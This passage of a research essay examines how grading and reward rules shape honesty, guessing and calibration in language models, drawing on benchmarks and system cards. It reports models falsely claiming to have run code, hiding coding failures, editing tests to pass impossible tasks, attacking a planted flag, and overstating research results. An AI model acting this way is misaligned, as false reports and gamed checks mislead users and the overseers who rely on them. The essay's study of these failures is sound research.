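Combining both parts in one reward can reinforce failed reasoning along with honesty. Suppose a model writes eight failed proofs of a hard theorem, claiming success in four and admitting failure in the other four. Standard GRPO gives the honest responses an advantage of +1, which reinforces everything in them, including the proofs. Ma and colleagues avoided a similar problem by rewarding stated confidence separately from the reasoning.

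In its work on "confessions", OpenAI rewards a model for a separate report of its shortcomings. If the reward for this report doesn't affect the reward for the answer, the model loses no reward by admitting a fault. An admission that lowered the answer's score would give the model an incentive not to report its faults.

Separate rewards still depend on what the grader can detect. Suppose a report earns 1 if it admits a real fault, or if it denies any fault and the grader finds none, and earns 0 otherwise. Let *f* be the chance that the response has a fault and *d* the chance that the grader finds a fault that is there. Admitting one earns *f* on average, and denying it earns 1 − *fd*, so admission pays only when

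*f* > 1/(1 + *d*).

With a perfect grader, the model should confess when a fault is more likely than not. Lu and colleagues' tests of image graders give realistic values of *d* for imperfect ones. With a full reference solution, *d* was 0.82, so the model should confess only when it is at least 55% sure of a fault. With only the final answer, *d* was 0.5 and the threshold rises to 67%, which means that training with a weak grader discourages a model from reporting moderate doubts.

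This calculation assumes that the grader confirms every real fault the model admits. This is plausible because checking a named error is easier than finding one. Shao and colleagues relied on the same difference when they used meta-verification to label new proofs automatically. A reward can use this difference by requiring the model to identify which step fails and why when it admits a fault.

In the logic puzzles that Bottman and Oblomkov used, a model could back either verdict with evidence that a program could check. When they rewarded only verdicts with valid evidence, the models stayed 90% to 99.5% honest throughout training. Most confessions can't be graded this way, because a model can point to a fault in its answer but usually can't prove that the answer has none.

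## What released models show

Comparisons of released models can show which ones guess more or state their confidence more accurately, but they seldom show why. Developers rarely disclose their grading rules, and the models also differ in size, data and later training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, credits the model's better behaviour to changes throughout its training, from the pretraining data to the grading during reinforcement learning, but doesn't explain how the grading changed. Some developers also train for honesty directly. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists honesty among that model's core training objectives. If such a model rarely bluffs, the rule used to grade its mathematics answers may have contributed little.

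### Guessing on factual questions

Kalai and colleagues used o4-mini and GPT-5-mini to show how scoring by accuracy favours guessing on SimpleQA. They also tested both models with an added instruction, telling them that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should guess if unsure.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
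| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

With the instruction, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two. The results also suggest that it had chosen well which questions to decline. It answered an extra 62% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 points, so fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without the instruction. OpenAI's earlier figures in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* differ somewhat but show the same pattern, with 75% of o4-mini's answers wrong and 26% of GPT-5-mini's.

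These results fit the guessing account, but they don't prove that o4-mini's training reward caused it to guess. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train both models to reason, so this kind of training doesn't always produce a model that guesses.

Some findings from 2025 also fit the account, although the models are now out of date. *AbstentionBench* reported that fine-tuning models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining, on average. In its system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported that o3 hallucinated on 33% of a set of questions about people, compared with 16% for the older o1. But o3 also got more of these questions right, which OpenAI attributed to its making more claims overall. The research group Transluce tested a pre-release version of o3 and found that it often claimed to have run code when it had no tool to do so. In one conversation it claimed to have used its own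 laptop. Transluce suggested that rewarding correct answers might encourage such false claims, but this was speculation because it had not seen the training process.

### Better confidence after longer reasoning

Reasoning models can be better than ordinary models at stating how sure they are. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six open reasoning models, built on four underlying models, with ordinary versions of those four. All had about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered trivia and exam questions and chose one of ten confidence ranges, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every measure of calibration.

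Higher accuracy doesn't explain all of this. On one trivia set, the reasoning version of GLM-4 got fewer questions right than the ordinary version (57% compared with 64%), but had a lower ECE (0.209 compared with 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 compared with 0.643). On another trivia set, the ordinary Qwen2.5 model chose one of the two highest confidence ranges for more than 80% of its answers. A reasoning model built on Qwen2.5 used more of the ranges, though it rarely chose one below 55%.

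To find out where the improvement came from, Yoon and colleagues interrupted the models at successive points in their reasoning and had them answer immediately. In one case, the model answered Cleisthenes every time, but its confidence rose when it recalled a supporting fact, fell when it considered Pericles and rose again when it ruled him out. Across many questions, the reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as they worked, while the ordinary models showed no significant trend.

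Removing the backtracking and the exploration of alternatives from the reasoning made calibration much worse. Prompting a model to think explicitly about its confidence helped only a little. Ordinary models also improved when the prompt contained examples of this slower style of reasoning. The benefit therefore seems to come from working on the problem itself. A long attempt can produce rival answers, dead ends and successful checks, which are all evidence about whether the final answer is right.

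Longer reasoning doesn't improve every kind of honesty. Yoon and colleagues report that Qwen3-32B was better calibrated with its thinking mode on. But Yin and colleagues report that when the smaller Qwen3-8B had only an irrelevant tool, it invented tool results more often with thinking mode on than off.

### The same model before and after reinforcement learning

Comparing an ordinary model with a finished reasoning model combines the effects of several training stages. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) separates two of them. It compares Qwen2.5 models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's solutions with two models that other developers had trained further with reinforcement learning. DeepCoder-14B was trained on programming and Skywork-OR1-32B on mathematics. The table shows how calibration changed from the imitation stage to the reinforcement learning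 stage.

| Test | DeepCoder: ECE | DeepCoder: AUROC | Skywork: ECE | Skywork: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME mathematics | 0.342 → 0.222 | 0.847 → 0.873 | 0.240 → 0.183 | 0.813 → 0.928 |
| GPQA science | 0.244 → 0.225 | 0.737 → 0.779 | 0.217 → 0.174 | 0.798 → 0.790 |
| LiveBench reasoning | 0.265 → 0.222 | 0.766 → 0.797 | 0.152 → 0.074 | 0.777 → 0.876 |
| SimpleQA facts | 0.719 → 0.705 | 0.613 → 0.632 | 0.702 → 0.624 | 0.611 → 0.615 |

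ECE fell in every case, and AUROC rose in all but one. Skywork was less accurate on the AIME problems than the model it started from (51.3% compared with 65.7%), so higher accuracy can't explain its better calibration there.

These results conflict with the training experiments by Damani and colleagues and Ma and colleagues, in which answer-only reward left stated confidence almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The length of the reasoning might explain the difference. Ma and colleagues trained with the model's thinking mode off, and Damani and colleagues' models wrote short responses, while Zeng and colleagues allowed up to 32,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning that teaches a model to check its work could make its stated confidence more reliable, even if the reward doesn't depend on that confidence. Varying only the length of the reasoning during training would test this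 explanation.

The improvement is less consistent on factual questions. Yoon and colleagues tested the same Skywork model and the model it was trained from on two trivia datasets. AUROC rose slightly on both, but ECE worsened from 0.042 to 0.052 on one and from 0.195 to 0.219 on the other.

At 32 billion parameters, the imitation stage alone lowered ECE on the AIME problems from 0.752 to 0.240, so comparing only the ordinary and finished models would overstate the effect of reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose from 9.7% to 65.7% at the same stage, which would explain most of the drop in ECE.

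The same mistake is possible with refusals. Zeng and colleagues counted how many questions each model declined to answer on SimpleQA and on FreshQA, a second set of factual questions.

| Model family | Ordinary version | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |

Refusals had almost disappeared before these models' own reinforcement learning began, so that stage had few left to remove. DeepSeek-R1's earlier answer-based training could still be partly responsible, because these models had learned from its solutions. DeepSeek-R1 declined 81 questions, while DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model from the same company, declined 480.

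Most of the extra answers were wrong. After the imitation stage, the larger Qwen model answered thousands more SimpleQA questions, but its accuracy rose only from 5.3% to 7.3%. Its ECE also rose, from 0.623 to 0.702. Part of that increase may be because Zeng and colleagues calculated ECE only for questions a model attempted, and the ordinary model had skipped many it didn't know.

### Telling frontier models what an error costs

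Kalai and colleagues tested whether leading models adjust their guessing when told the penalty for a mistake. In February 2026, they gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using default settings.

They also tried a simple consistency check to reduce errors. A model answers a question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it submits the first. Otherwise, it abstains. The table shows the results when the prompt didn't mention scoring. The shares of wrong and declined answers are derived from the paper's scores.

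| Model | One answer: right / wrong / declined | With consistency check: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% / 1% | 61% / 9% / 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% / 7% | 42% / 14% / 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% / 4% | 36% / 15% / 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% / 33% | 34% / 20% / 46% |

The check removed many more wrong answers than right ones, but it lowered every model's accuracy. A developer who reports only accuracy would therefore have a reason not to use it.

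The researchers then added open rubrics with abstention thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 (penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9). The next table gives the average scores at the two lowest penalties.

| Model | No penalty: one answer → with check | Penalty of 1: one answer → with check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
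| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check now improved every score, including accuracy, but the accuracy result depends on a change to the check. When errors carried no penalty and the model's two answers disagreed, the researchers had it choose the better one instead of abstaining. The rubric helped by indicating which version of the check to use.

Stating the rule also changed the models' behaviour when the check wasn't used. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the prompt told it to guess, so the ordinary test had understated what it knew. GPT-5 scored 0.18 when it was told about a penalty of 1, and 0.05 when the same penalty applied but it wasn't told.

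Without the check, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, which is below the stated threshold. With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough to avoid negative scores.

### Newer models on AA-Omniscience

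The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes more recent results from its benchmark, introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score, like TruthRL's default truthfulness score, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

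When the AA-Omniscience benchmark appeared in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8, and only two other models were above zero. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to a low rate of hallucination, and the positions of OpenAI's and xAI's models mainly to higher accuracy. Scores were much higher by the time GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page lists Astra at 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 43 on the original version of the test.

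Much of that progress came from answering more questions correctly. Fable 5.1 got 67% of the questions right, so it would have scored 34 even if it had answered all the others wrong. Its actual score was nine points higher because it declined some questions or answered them only partly.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis revised its test to remove questions that had become too easy. On the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy. The published figures imply the following approximate results for Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.1.

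| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 2 |

For these responses, Fable 5.1 is the better choice only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about half the benefit of a right one. The last column is hypothetical, since either model might decline to answer more often if told that each error loses three points. Still, in late 2026 a model can lead in accuracy while giving over four times as many wrong answers as a rival.

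Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, but defines it differently from Wei and colleagues, as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11%, and Fable 5.1's works out to roughly 70%. This measures how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer, but a model can get a low rate by declining to answer almost every question. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on the original test, at 1%.

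### How OpenAI's models report their own work

Developers' own figures can be hard to interpret. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it gave the model's hallucination rate on an internal test as 4.2%, then 2%, then 4.2% again, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. The rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, but a variation of that size is about as large as Astra's entire rate. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, said that the system card barely describes the test and doesn't give the number of questions. Astra had a lower rate than Sol in every version of the figures, but an error rate alone doesn't show whether a model answers more questions correctly or declines to answer more often when it is uncertain.

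OpenAI also tested Astra on real conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol, and the difference was largest at very low reasoning settings. Longer reasoning is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the improvement.

Two other tests in the system card examine what the model tells users about its own work. In one, OpenAI chose coding tasks that tend to elicit false reports, such as claiming to have run checks that the model hadn't run. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. In the other, the task would normally require a search, but the search tool was unavailable. Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as Astra did.

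Both tests omitted the standard instructions that OpenAI uses in its products to discourage deception, so they compare the models' underlying tendencies rather than how often users see false reports. The results may also make Astra look more honest than it is. OpenAI lists the model's awareness of being tested as a limitation of its evidence, and describes cases in which models reason about how a grader will score them. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, which makes misreporting harder to detect from that text.

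The next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, may have been worse. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, cites a report in The New Stack that OpenAI's tests found the model twice as likely to hide coding failures. Owen notes that the headline doesn't identify the comparison model and that the reports give no cause. According to Constantin (2026), in *Not solved*, OpenAI had also disclosed six cases of its models hiding mistakes and making up data in September 2026. These selected cases show that the problem persists, but not how common it is.

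### Impossible tasks and research reports

A task that can't be done honestly tests whether a model will admit failure. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) creates such tasks by changing the unit tests of programming problems to contradict the written instructions. A model can then pass only by cheating, for instance by editing the tests or special-casing their inputs. GPT-5 cheated on more than half of the impossible problems based on SWE-bench. It cheated much less often when it could stop and report that something was wrong, so it had cheated partly because it lacked an acceptable way to give up.

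OpenAI used a similar idea with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models try to break into computer systems and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI selected some of the hardest problems, including ones that might be impossible, and planted a second flag in the surrounding test software, where it was easier to steal. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol made a substantial attack on the planted flag in 55.4% of attempts. Astra never did, and it retrieved the real flag in 1.3% of attempts.

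OpenAI says it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions on other training tasks, but didn't build tasks with planted flags to target this test. What Astra learned from those penalties could therefore have carried over to an unfamiliar task. Comparing Astra with Sol can't confirm this, because the two models differ in many other ways. OpenAI also cautions that a test with two planted targets provides limited evidence about other situations.

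Honesty is harder to grade in research, where a model must judge the significance of its own results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated these results. A program can check the size of a gain, but a claim that a method is promising has no answer key. If developers train models on research reports, a judge model or a rubric has to score such claims, and both have rewarded unsupported claims in training experiments.
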